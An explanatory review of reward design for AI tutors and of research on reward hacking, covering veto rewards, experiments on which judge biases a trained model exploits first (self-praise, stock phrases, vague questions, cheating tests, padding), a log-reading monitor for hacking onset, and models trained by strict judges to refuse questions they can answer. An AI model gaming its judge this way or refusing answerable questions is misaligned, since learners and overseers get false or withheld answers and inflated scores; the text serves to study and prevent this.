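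Some rewards score surface features on purpose. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) describes a Socratic tutor, which teaches mainly by asking questions. One part of its reward scores cues such as rhetorical questions and analogies, because children in its logs tended to respond to them. A misleading analogy would score as well on this part as a good one.

### The same four replies under a sum and a veto

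Suppose a judge uses the same five qualities to mark the four replies to the student who added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5. The marks are again an illustration. Reply C, the false explanation that gives 1/3 as the answer, gets all five points for its short steps and its closing question about why the method matters. The others get three each. Reply A, for example, loses one point for asking two questions at once and another for doing little to stimulate curiosity.

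| | A: plain diagnosis | B: praise for 2/5 | C: false explanation | D: full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five qualities | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Advantage | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Five qualities, plus 1 if true | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Advantage | 0.00 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 |
| The same sum, but −15 if false | 4 | −15 | −15 | 4 |
| Advantage | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

Adding one point for truth hardly helps, because Reply C still beats Reply A by 5 to 4 and is the only reply that GRPO reinforces. Truth would have to be worth more than two points for Reply A to win, and even a weight just above two could be too small if the tutor later learned to collect more style points. A weight above five would always be enough, because a reply can earn at most five points for style, but the sum would then work like a veto.

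The veto reverses the result for Reply C. It also gives Reply D the same advantage as Reply A, because it rejects only replies that contain errors, and Reply D is correct even though it does the student's work.

### How ClinTutor-R1's veto works

After the early experiments, He and colleagues replaced the generic rewards with a rubric that has three axes:

- **Structure:** the output has the required format; the notes summarise the discussion accurately and fit the case's teaching steps; the message is an open question to the whole group, not a statement or an answer.
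- **Analysis:** the notes assess each student accurately, and they identify what the group agrees on, disputes and has missed.
- **Clinical accuracy and safety:** every medical claim is correct, in the notes as well as the message; the guidance puts patient safety first and contains nothing harmful or misleading.

A judge scores each of these seven criteria from −2 to +2. Format, medical accuracy and safety carry a veto:

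reward = (1 − V) × sum of scores + V × (−15)

V is 1 if any of those three scores is negative, and 0 otherwise. A reply that avoids the veto scores at least 0 on three criteria and at least −2 on the other four, so its total is at least −8. An appendix adds an eighth criterion, on reading images, which lowers this minimum to −10. Every vetoed reply therefore ranks below every reply that isn't vetoed. Under a plain sum, a false and unsafe reply could lose four points on the clinical criteria, gain ten on the rest and finish with +6, which is higher than the +4 of an accurate, safe reply that scores zero on everything else.

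Of the two shortcuts, only failing to correct a dangerous idea can trigger the rubric's veto. Announcing the diagnosis just lowers the tutor's score on asking an open question, and the tutor could recover those points elsewhere.

A penalty this large also means that, while vetoes are common, training reinforces mediocre teaching because it avoids the veto. If four replies earn rewards of 12, 10, 8 and −15, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.76, +0.57, +0.39 and −1.72, so the reply with 8 becomes more likely. If the group contained only the three passing replies, that reply would have an advantage of −1.22 and become less likely.

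The veto applied to 8–12% of the tutor's replies early in training and to less than 2% later. He and colleagues conclude that the tutor learned where the limits are, which is plausible, but the rate alone is weak evidence for it. The veto covers both unsafe advice and badly formatted output, so the rate would fall if the tutor only learned the format. It would also fall if the judge missed the tutor's remaining errors.

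Training the tutor without the veto gives better evidence. GPT-4.1 scored the different versions from 1 to 10 on cases they had not seen in training:

| Version | Teaching | Group management | Medical accuracy and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.58 | 7.83 | 7.65 |
| Trained without the veto | 8.30 | 8.39 | 6.92 |
| Trained with the veto | 8.33 | 8.41 | 8.26 |

Without the veto, training raised the teaching score by 0.72 and lowered the safety score by 0.73. A developer who looked only at the first two columns couldn't tell the two trained versions apart. On a second set of cases, based on real patient records, the safety score fell from 7.40 to 7.15 without the veto and rose to 8.53 with it.

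The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The safety rubric GPT-4.1 used for evaluation, like the one used in training, lets one dangerous statement override everything else. Oddly, a version trained without the clinical axis scored 7.55 on safety, higher than the version that kept the clinical scores and lost only the veto. The version without the clinical axis may still have had the veto, but He and colleagues don't specify.

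In addition to the reward, two other language-model agents review each of the tutor's draft messages in the simulated discussions before the students see it. A specialist checks the medical facts. A safety supervisor checks for dangerous suggestions, ethical problems, bias, privacy leaks and harsh language, and is told to leave the facts to the specialist. If either rejects the draft, the tutor revises it. Removing the specialist lowered the safety score from 8.26 to 7.81, and removing the supervisor lowered it to 7.73.

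### What the experts and the students rated

Three experts in medical education rated 100 anonymised dialogues on a ten-point scale. ClinTutor-R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on teaching (8.84 to 8.30) and group management (8.92 to 8.42), but the two scored almost the same on medical accuracy and safety (8.57 to 8.52).

Two hundred medical students then tried the tutors in an online demo. They rated ClinTutor-R1 above o3 for instructional quality (8.89 to 8.66) and were more willing to recommend it (8.70 to 8.04), though they found o3 more pleasant to interact with (8.55 to 8.25). The students took no test of learning, and He and colleagues acknowledge that measuring lasting gains will take longer trials. Neither the experts nor the students rated the version without the veto, so these results don't show what the veto contributed.

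Another experiment tested more directly whether the tutor corrects mistakes. In 300 simulated cases, He and colleagues planted an error, such as a false fact or an unsafe proposal, in one of four students. They counted a success if that student admitted and corrected the error in the next turn. ClinTutor-R1 succeeded in 88.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 81.5%. This suggests that ClinTutor-R1 no longer avoids corrections to stay agreeable, although a simulated student may accept correction more readily than a person would.

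### Giving the judge the right answer

A veto works only if the judge detects the error, and a reference solution should make that easier. The judge in *PEARL* is given the problem, a reference solution, the whole dialogue and the simulated student's state. That state includes which of the necessary ideas the student has mastered and traits such as attention and perseverance. The judge can therefore consider whether a hint gave this student more help than they needed, which the tutor's reply alone wouldn't show.

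PEARL gives the tutor a positive reward only if it passes a gate, which checks whether the tutor completed the lesson, not whether its explanations were accurate. Completion includes helping the student reach the correct answer, so a lesson that ends with a wrong answer may fail. But a false explanation that reaches the right answer by luck, like the KMP-Bench reference reply about the digit A, could still pass.

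Accuracy is otherwise one of eight equally weighted dimensions in PEARL, which calculates a separate advantage for each dimension and averages them. In a group of eight lessons, the lowest possible advantage on one dimension is about −2.6, which a lesson gets when it scores below the other seven lessons and they all tie. If the only inaccurate lesson in the group has advantages that average more than about +0.4 on the other seven dimensions, training still reinforces it.

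The tutor's accuracy improved, but by much less than some other qualities. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which played no part in the training reward, scored the tutor before and after training. The score for accuracy rose from 85.7 to 88.6 out of 100, while the score for encouraging students to reflect on their reasoning rose from 37.0 to 82.6. Accuracy had less room to improve. PEARL's own judge recorded a bigger gain in accuracy, from 87.9 to 94.0. Most of that gain appeared only after the researchers penalised long dialogues, which cut the average lesson from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 and gave the tutor fewer chances to say something false.

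PEARL's judge agreed with experienced teachers on 82.0% of 300 pairs of dialogues, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.1 and 50.7% for Ped-RM. The comparison puts Ped-RM at a disadvantage because it scores single replies, not whole dialogues. The researchers didn't test their judge without a reference solution, so the comparison also doesn't show how much the solution helped. No human students took part in the study. Teachers comparing complete lessons generally preferred the trained tutor to its base model, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to the trained tutor.

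Petukhova and colleagues check each reply for factual errors before rating the teaching, which is closer to a veto, though they use this check only in evaluation, not as a training reward. GPT-5 compares the reply with the correct solution, and a reply that fails scores zero in total. A reply that passes earns up to one point each for identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear.

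Their results show how misleading teaching scores can be without the zeros. When GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, replied to students who had made a mistake, only 16% of its replies passed the fact check. Of those, 93% gave good guidance, so just 15% of all its replies to these students were both factually sound and good guidance. For GPT-5 that figure was 88%, although GPT-5 was judging its own replies. The check can also fail a reply for a typo or for inventing the student's name, which would be a harsh reason to veto good teaching.

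*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) describes a "Gatekeeper" that looks for direct answers, ethical violations and invented links between subjects before the tutor can receive any reward for quality. Its reference for checking the links is a knowledge graph, a structured map of concepts and how they relate, rather than a worked solution. EDUARDO uses pass/fail gates and also tests the student on a new problem.

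### Errors that a veto lets through

If the judge misses the arithmetic error in Reply C, the reply keeps its five style points and gains the point for truth. The four rewards are then 4, −15, 6 and 4, and Reply C gets the highest advantage, +0.73, compared with +0.50 for Reply A. The veto still penalizes the crude false praise in Reply B, so training could teach a tutor to avoid obvious errors but make plausible ones.

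Judges can disagree widely about what counts as a failure. Petukhova and colleagues had two judges rate the SocraticLM replies that passed the fact check. When the student had made a mistake, GPT-5 rated 87% of the replies as failing to identify it. LoMTL, a small model built to grade tutoring, failed only 6% of the same replies and gave most of the others partial credit. A veto for unrecognised mistakes would therefore have rejected most of these replies with GPT-5 as the judge, but few with LoMTL. Neither judge is clearly right, since both agreed only moderately with human preferences in a separate comparison.

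*RL-Powered Hint Generation for Adaptive Math Tutoring* (Ravindren, 2026), a student project, trained a very small model to write hints. One version drifted into generic commentary such as "What do we know about the problem?", whatever the problem was. That line contains no error and reveals no answer, so a veto would not reject it. Some of the project's figures contradict each other, so it is useful only as an example.

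To showcase ClinTutor-R1, He and colleagues chose a reply with a subtler fault. A woman has neck pain after a car crash, and a simulated student called Robert sees no obvious fracture or dislocation on her X-ray. The untrained base model tells the students that they have missed a fracture in the second neck vertebra, which has made the bone slip out of line. ClinTutor-R1 instead tells Robert that he "astutely noted the absence of obvious fractures", then asks what clues might suggest "an alignment issue such as spondylolisthesis" (a slipped vertebra).

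The praise may be literally true because of the word "obvious", but it still confirms the observation that was leading the group astray, and the question names the condition the students were supposed to discover. Both early shortcuts appear in a mild form. The specialist agent would have struggled to catch the first, because its published instructions give it the tutor's message and the patient's account in everyday language, but not the X-ray. He and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's reply corrects the error efficiently, but they present ClinTutor-R1's reply as better teaching.

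## Which flaws of a judge training exploits first

Every judge accepts some bad replies, but a model trained against a judge doesn't learn to produce all of them. Two experiments from 2026 studied which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first. Both used small models. One deliberately added a bias to the judge, and the other taught the model to misbehave occasionally before the main training began. Neither involved tutoring, so applying their results to tutor models is an inference.

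### A judge with one known bias

A judge's score mixes true quality with bias, and a developer normally can't separate the two. Wang and colleagues built a training setup in which they could. CHERRL (short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) has two judges, both running on the model Qwen3.5-27B. The clean judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. The other judge only checks whether the answer has one chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The reward is:

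reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The model trains on the sum of the clean score and the added bonus, while the researchers record the two separately. The clean score contains no bonus, but it can still be wrong because this judge makes mistakes too. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers themselves, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

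The experiments tested four features: particular words, well-wishing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. Each of the eight runs paired one feature with one of two task sets and used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. The task sets were HealthBench, which contains health questions with rubrics, and VerInstruct, which contains instructions with specific constraints.

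Wang and colleagues combined two signals to date the onset of hacking. One is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means one answer in five has the feature. The other is the share of top-scoring answers that have the feature, which they measured with text-matching rules. The onset is the first step at which both signals pass a threshold. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

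### Why the model found some biases late

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over 12 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Well-wishing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
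| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The odds ratio measures how the feature was associated with good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common. For example, if 10% of poor answers contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.57 would mean that about 6% of good answers did.

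Wang and colleagues conclude that a model finds a judge's bias sooner when the feature the judge favors tends to appear in good answers. Training reinforces whatever features good answers contain. Self-praise mostly appeared in poor answers, whose low clean scores discouraged it, so the model took more than 450 steps to exploit that bias.

The evidence is better for the late discoveries than for the early ones. Even the highest ratios are barely above 1, so none of these features was strongly tied to good work. The middle of the table is also unstable. The researchers repeated two of the runs, the format on VerInstruct and the words on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. In both repeats, the format had the higher odds ratio, but its onset came more than 180 steps later than that of the words. This comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ, but little of the pattern would remain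 without the two self-praise runs.

After its discovery, a bias spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. On HealthBench, the share of top-scoring answers containing the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The share using the three-part format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time.

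The two runs without hacking rewarded well-wishing phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were so rare in those tasks that the model didn't come across them often enough. They expect longer training would eventually produce hacking there too, but didn't test this.

The self-praise bias took longest to find and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bias raised the score to 47.4. Training with the word bias raised it only to 44.4 and with the well-wishing bias to 43.2, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On a test of instruction following, the VerInstruct models scored 33.3 after training without a bias and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias.

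A general benchmark did not always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards the same habits. A developer who checks a tutoring model with a second judge that also rewards surface features could be falsely reassured in the same way.

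### Finding the onset in training logs

Most developers have no clean score to compare with, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could find when the exploitation began without one. Their detector is a language-model agent that reads the training logs (step, prompt, answer, total score and rubric). It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears at different steps, and then searches more closely around the point where its frequency starts to rise.

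The best version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 120 steps in total. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, but the start of hacking in that run was hard to identify anyway because the change was so gradual. The other five estimates were each within 16 steps. A simpler monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

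These are good results, but the test was fairly easy. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted bias that visibly changed the wording or layout. Even so, a second version of the agent identified when self-praise began on HealthBench to within one step but described the problem as a formatting template. In a tutor's logs, an agent like this could probably spot stock praise, which looks much the same every time, but false explanations would be harder to spot because their errors vary.

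### Counting how often a flaw earns a reward

A real judge has many flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of them a model would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers, using a judge that compares the model's answer with the correct one. Some judges also accept replies that contain no mathematics, and the study covers 14 patterns of this kind, such as stray symbols, unsupported claims to be correct and messages to the grader.

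Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two gives the pattern's exposure, here counted per training step:

exposure = replies per step × share of replies with the flaw × false-positive rate for that flaw

A flaw's exposure is the expected number of replies with that flaw that the judge wrongly rewards per step at the start of training. It is zero if the model never produces the flaw or the judge always rejects it.

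Without intervention, the model produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so the researchers seeded them. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with flawed replies, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these amounts across three versions of the model so that every pattern appeared at each level.

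The 36 main runs each had 300 steps of 256 replies. Of these runs, 24 combined four judges with hard or easy problems, nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeded flaws. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong but accepted replies of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, training first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is its false-positive rate multiplied by its frequency. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six runs, and the most common pattern in only two. In five runs, the pattern exploited first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

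Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation began. Doubling it about halved the number of steps beforehand, as one would expect if a pattern takes over after being rewarded a certain number of times. The patterns that took over had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then.

A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of a balanced sample of the model's answers correctly, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. When that judge's base model did the grading, it was right on 93.3%, but the model exploited it in only one of three runs because the base model accepted the flawed replies less often.

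The three control runs showed no exploitation, so these experiments show how seeded flaws compete, not how often flaws would emerge unaided. Six extra runs used lighter seeding, with two patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the other more readily accepted, and they recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the predictions based on exposure were correct about which pattern would be exploited first and in what time window.

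It was less reliable for later stages of training. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Early on, a flaw spreads if it collects more rewards than its rivals. Once it appears in most replies, the judge accepts most replies, so GRPO favours only a flaw that the judge accepts even more often. A flaw with a high false-positive rate is therefore still a danger even if it is too rare to spread at first.

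### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. It never occurred on easy problems, which the model had solved five to seven times. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, exploitation occurred in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones.

This might happen because GRPO gives an accepted reply a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the other replies to the same problem. A trick that works is therefore reinforced more strongly when the model can rarely earn the reward honestly. If the judge accepts only one of eight replies, that reply gets an advantage of about +2.6. If it accepts six, each gets about +0.6. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of replies to hard problems and 61–67% of replies to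 easy ones, so an accepted flaw got about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems.

The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that most of five much larger models hacked more often as tasks got harder, although it tested finished models rather than training them.

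A tutor model's hard cases would be students whose mistakes it can't diagnose. With these students, a vague question or warm reassurance might be the only kind of reply that earns any reward, so training would teach the tutor to bluff where the student most needs a real diagnosis.

### A hypothetical tutor with two flaws

Suppose a tutor model produces 256 replies per training step and has two bad habits. These numbers are invented:

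| | Vague question | Warmly confirmed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies | 20% | 2% |
| Replies per step | 51 | 5 |
| Judge wrongly accepts | 10% | 60% |
| Rewarded replies per step (exposure) | 5.1 | 3.1 |

Judged by exposure, the vague question should spread first, because the judge rewards about five of these replies at each step, compared with about three confirmed mistakes. A developer who looked only at the false-positive rates would worry about the confirmed mistakes instead, because the judge accepts them six times as often.

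That prediction holds only if the judge accepts the flawed type of reply more often than the average reply to the same prompt, because GRPO reinforces only replies that beat that average. If the judge accepts 20% of all replies but only 10% of vague questions, training makes vague questions rarer, even though they earn five rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues saw something like this when they blocked one pattern in a test. The frequency of the pattern predicted to replace it stayed flat because the judge accepted that pattern only 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for all replies.

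They offer a second score that takes this into account. Apart from a factor that is the same for every flaw in a run, it is:

score = share of replies × (false-positive rate for the flaw − acceptance rate for all replies)

If the judge accepts 20% of all replies, the vague question scores 0.20 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.020 and the confirmed mistake scores 0.02 × (0.60 − 0.20) = +0.008, so the confirmed mistake would spread first. The vague question would spread first only if the judge accepted fewer than about 4.4% of all replies.

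Both scores ranked the winning flaw first in all 12 main runs with exploitation and all six lighter-dose runs, so the experiments hardly tested cases like this one. The arithmetic of GRPO favours the second score. A judge that gives marks out of ten instead of accepting or rejecting would need another version of the score, based on how far above average each flaw scores.

### How the two accounts of discovery fit together

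Wang and colleagues explain early discovery by a feature's link with good work, and Lyu and colleagues explain it by how often a flaw earns a reward, but the two explanations are compatible. Every feature in CHERRL earned the same bonus, so differences in timing had to come mostly from how often the model produced each one. The odds ratio suggests whether ordinary training would make a feature more or less common, while exposure measures how common the flaw is at the start. Wang and colleagues didn't report starting frequencies with their odds ratios, so nobody can check whether exposure alone would have predicted their results.

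The flaws also differ in whether they can appear alongside good work. Self-praise or a pet phrase can be added to a good answer, but the 14 maths patterns replace the answer entirely. Tutoring has both kinds of flaw. Praise can accompany an excellent diagnosis, so training on good lessons may spread it before the judge's bias has much effect. A vague question replaces the diagnosis, so training reinforces it only if the judge rewards the question itself.

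Neither account covers much of how the rest of the training setup affects timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which models learned to write code and could cheat the tests. Models that cheated more often at the start did not always reach onset, the point of cheating in half their attempts, sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing. Putting easy problems first tended to bring onset forward, possibly because the hard problems, where honest solutions are rare, then bunch together at the end. Four problem orders chosen with a simulator nearly doubled the time to onset, on average, compared with four standard orders. Exposure is therefore more reliable for ranking flaws within one run than for comparing different runs.

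It is also unclear how well the idea of competing flaws fits a judge whose errors nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and had three stronger judges check the rubric points that the training judge had newly credited. With a weak training judge, the share of these points that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But the kinds of error hardly changed during training, and none became dominant. The judge kept crediting criteria that an answer only partly met, claims it left unstated, and loosely related content. These categories are broad, so one habit, such as writing longer answers, might contribute to all three.

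### Auditing a tutor and its judge before training

A developer could apply these findings before training, first by listing the flaws to look for. A reasonable start is the types of losing reply that Shi and colleagues sorted, plus replies that confirm a student's mistake or give a wrong diagnosis. The list should also include mixed cases, such as an example from *EduFair-Bench* in which a tutor asks a chemistry student to recall a reason and then gives the reason in the same turn. The judge credited the tutor with guiding the student and leaving them something to do, but the human annotator credited it with neither.

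The developer then samples replies from the starting tutor on its training prompts and counts each flaw. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 replies per set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates. If a flaw never appears in 4,000 replies, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, which at 256 replies per step means an exposure of at most 0.19. No pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 increased sharply in their main runs.

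This step is much harder for tutoring. Text-matching rules can find replies that contain no mathematics, but someone has to read a reply to tell whether it misdiagnoses the student. A smaller sample saves labour but makes the ranking less certain. Among 500 replies, a developer might find ten that warmly confirm a student's mistake, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%. With a false-positive rate of 60%, the exposure would be between 1.7 and 5.6, so the developer couldn't tell whether it is above or below the vague question's 5.1.

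The research group EleutherAI has explored a quicker way to estimate how often a model commits very rare exploits. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards the exploit, measure how often the model goes on to commit it, and correct for how unlikely the model was to start that way on its own. A tutor's developer might do the same with the opening words of a false confirmation.

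The next thing to measure is the judge's false-positive rate for each flaw, using the same prompt and settings as in training. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind on generated maths tutoring dialogues in which the tutor deliberately followed or broke 12 teaching rules, and had experts check a sample. The judge was right 84.4% of the time overall. It made no mistakes on one of the rules about emotional support, but was right only 77% of the time about whether the tutor had given too much away and 72% about whether it had adapted its explanation. It was too strict on six rules and too lenient on three. The leniency matters most here, because a tutor in training can exploit it. The same model wrote and judged the dialogues, so the judge may be less accurate on another tutor's replies.

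Testing the judge on pairs of replies is also useful, since GRPO depends on which reply scores higher. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* with graders of explanations for access-control decisions, where software can compute exactly which facts mattered. One over-generous grader did not penalize irrelevant facts and preferred the worse explanation in about one pair in five. A model trained against it learned to pad its explanations. The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Graders whose scores were too high or too low overall, but who mostly ranked the explanations correctly, did little harm. The damage varied a lot in repeat experiments, so a pair test is better for choosing between judges than for estimating how much damage training will do.

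With these numbers, the developer can calculate exposure and the second score for every flaw, separately for easy and hard students. If a flaw ranks near the top, the developer should change the judge's prompt, add a veto or use different starting data. The developer then needs to recalculate the ranking, because fixing one flaw moves another up. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, a different one took over only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

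The audit covers only the listed flaws and the tutor as it was before training. The developer would need to repeat it periodically during training, looking especially for rare flaws with high false-positive rates. In the hypothetical tutor, that means watching for replies that warmly confirm a student's mistake, even if vague questions become common first.

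## What a model takes over from its judge, and why adding judges may not help

A tutor in use works on problems that its judge never saw, and only some of what the judge rewarded in training carries over to them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured what carries over, using trivia questions instead of tutoring. In 814 runs, they trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know".

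An accepted answer scores 1, a rejected one scores 0, and "I don't know" scores 0.5, so answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the grader accepts more than half the time. Each run trained the model with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five judges about the same size as the models, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and one of the small judges with the reference answer in its prompt.

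The small judges return a probability that an answer is right. At a threshold of 0.5, they accepted so many wrong answers that the models hardly learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore also ran strict versions, raising the threshold until a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. On one question set, about 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any grader that strict has to reject at least 58% of the right answers, however well it tells right answers from wrong ones. The judge determines only which answers are rejected, since the threshold is set to fix how many.

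### Verdicts on single answers

A lenient judge rewards some wrong answers, and the model memorises them. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Another grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so the model had no pattern to learn. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance.

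The models hardly picked up their judges' correct verdicts either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with its untrained version, which answered by a simple rule. It sampled 32 answers to each question, gave the most common one, and abstained where the samples agreed least, as often as the trained model did. Both were scored on a scale where 100 means that every answer is right and constant abstention earns 50. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below their untrained versions. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above, and those whose judge saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but chance could explain both of these gains.

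Training mostly taught the models to do in one attempt what they could already do in 32 attempts. The grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. A reward can only select among answers the model already produces, and the grader isn't available when the model answers a new question.

### How eleven rejections removed a category

Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states on a separate test list, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, but for only 1% of the present-day capitals it could already name. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so training had not erased the answers.

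Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. For the Roman Republic, the judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right, which was below the threshold of 0.98.

To confirm that these verdicts were the cause, the researchers copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers:

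| Rejected, of the twelve | Former-state capitals refused: Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections gave 9% and 54%. The effect also appeared with a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. With that grader, Llama refused 5% of the capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected all twelve.

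GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why a few verdicts matter so much. If a model answers "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once, and the judge rejects "Rome", the "I don't know" gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "Rome" gets −0.38. If the judge accepts "Rome", the signs flip. The model can also detect from a new question's wording that it concerns a former state, so it can give the same response there.

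The model's behaviour was more extreme than the judge's. The strict version of another judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. The models it trained refused 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones. A more lenient OLMo judge rejected 44% of the former-state answers, and its models refused only 7%. Training seems to push a partial tendency in the judge towards all-or-nothing behaviour in the model.

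The effect extended beyond capitals to questions asking which country a place is in. Llama models trained with the strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions of this kind that they had previously answered correctly and with confidence. With an equally strict grader that rejected right answers at random, the figure was 42%.

### Why accuracy and abstention rates hid the loss

A judge's strictness largely determines how often a model abstains, and its pattern of rejections determines which questions the model abstains on. Models trained with the strict judges refused to answer 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer. Models trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same overall abstention rate. Compared with those models, the judges' models refused more questions of some kinds and fewer of others.

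A small category also has little effect on an average. Llama could correctly answer only 11 questions about former-state capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions, so losing all of them would lower its accuracy by about 1.5 points. With the lenient grader, the models that lost 90% of the category abstained on slightly fewer test questions overall than those that kept it (6% compared with 8%).

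### Preferences about form

Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted right answers plus most wrong answers of five words or more. In all eight runs, the model gave longer answers to new questions too. The table shows how large each effect was on new questions, as a share of its size on training questions:

| What the grader did | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarded arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
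| Rewarded wrong answers that one judge accepts | 9% |
| Rejected the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Rewarded long answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to chosen kinds of question | 77–87% |

A judge's own rejections probably fall in the middle because only some of them follow a pattern the model can recognise.

A change in the form of a model's answers can be useful. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered one question set in full sentences and got right about a third of the questions it used to get wrong, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. In a bad case, a smaller model trained without the usual penalty for drifting from its original behaviour answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

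### Five judges with the same weakness

Using several judges may not fix the weakness of one. Yue and Vance had five judges vote, accepted an answer if at least three of them did, and set the thresholds so that the jury accepted 35% of answers. The jury was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected eleven of the twelve former-state training answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. After training, Qwen refused 85% of the questions in that category and Llama refused 95%.

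The judges came from different developers but made many of the same mistakes. In a comparison of four of them, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

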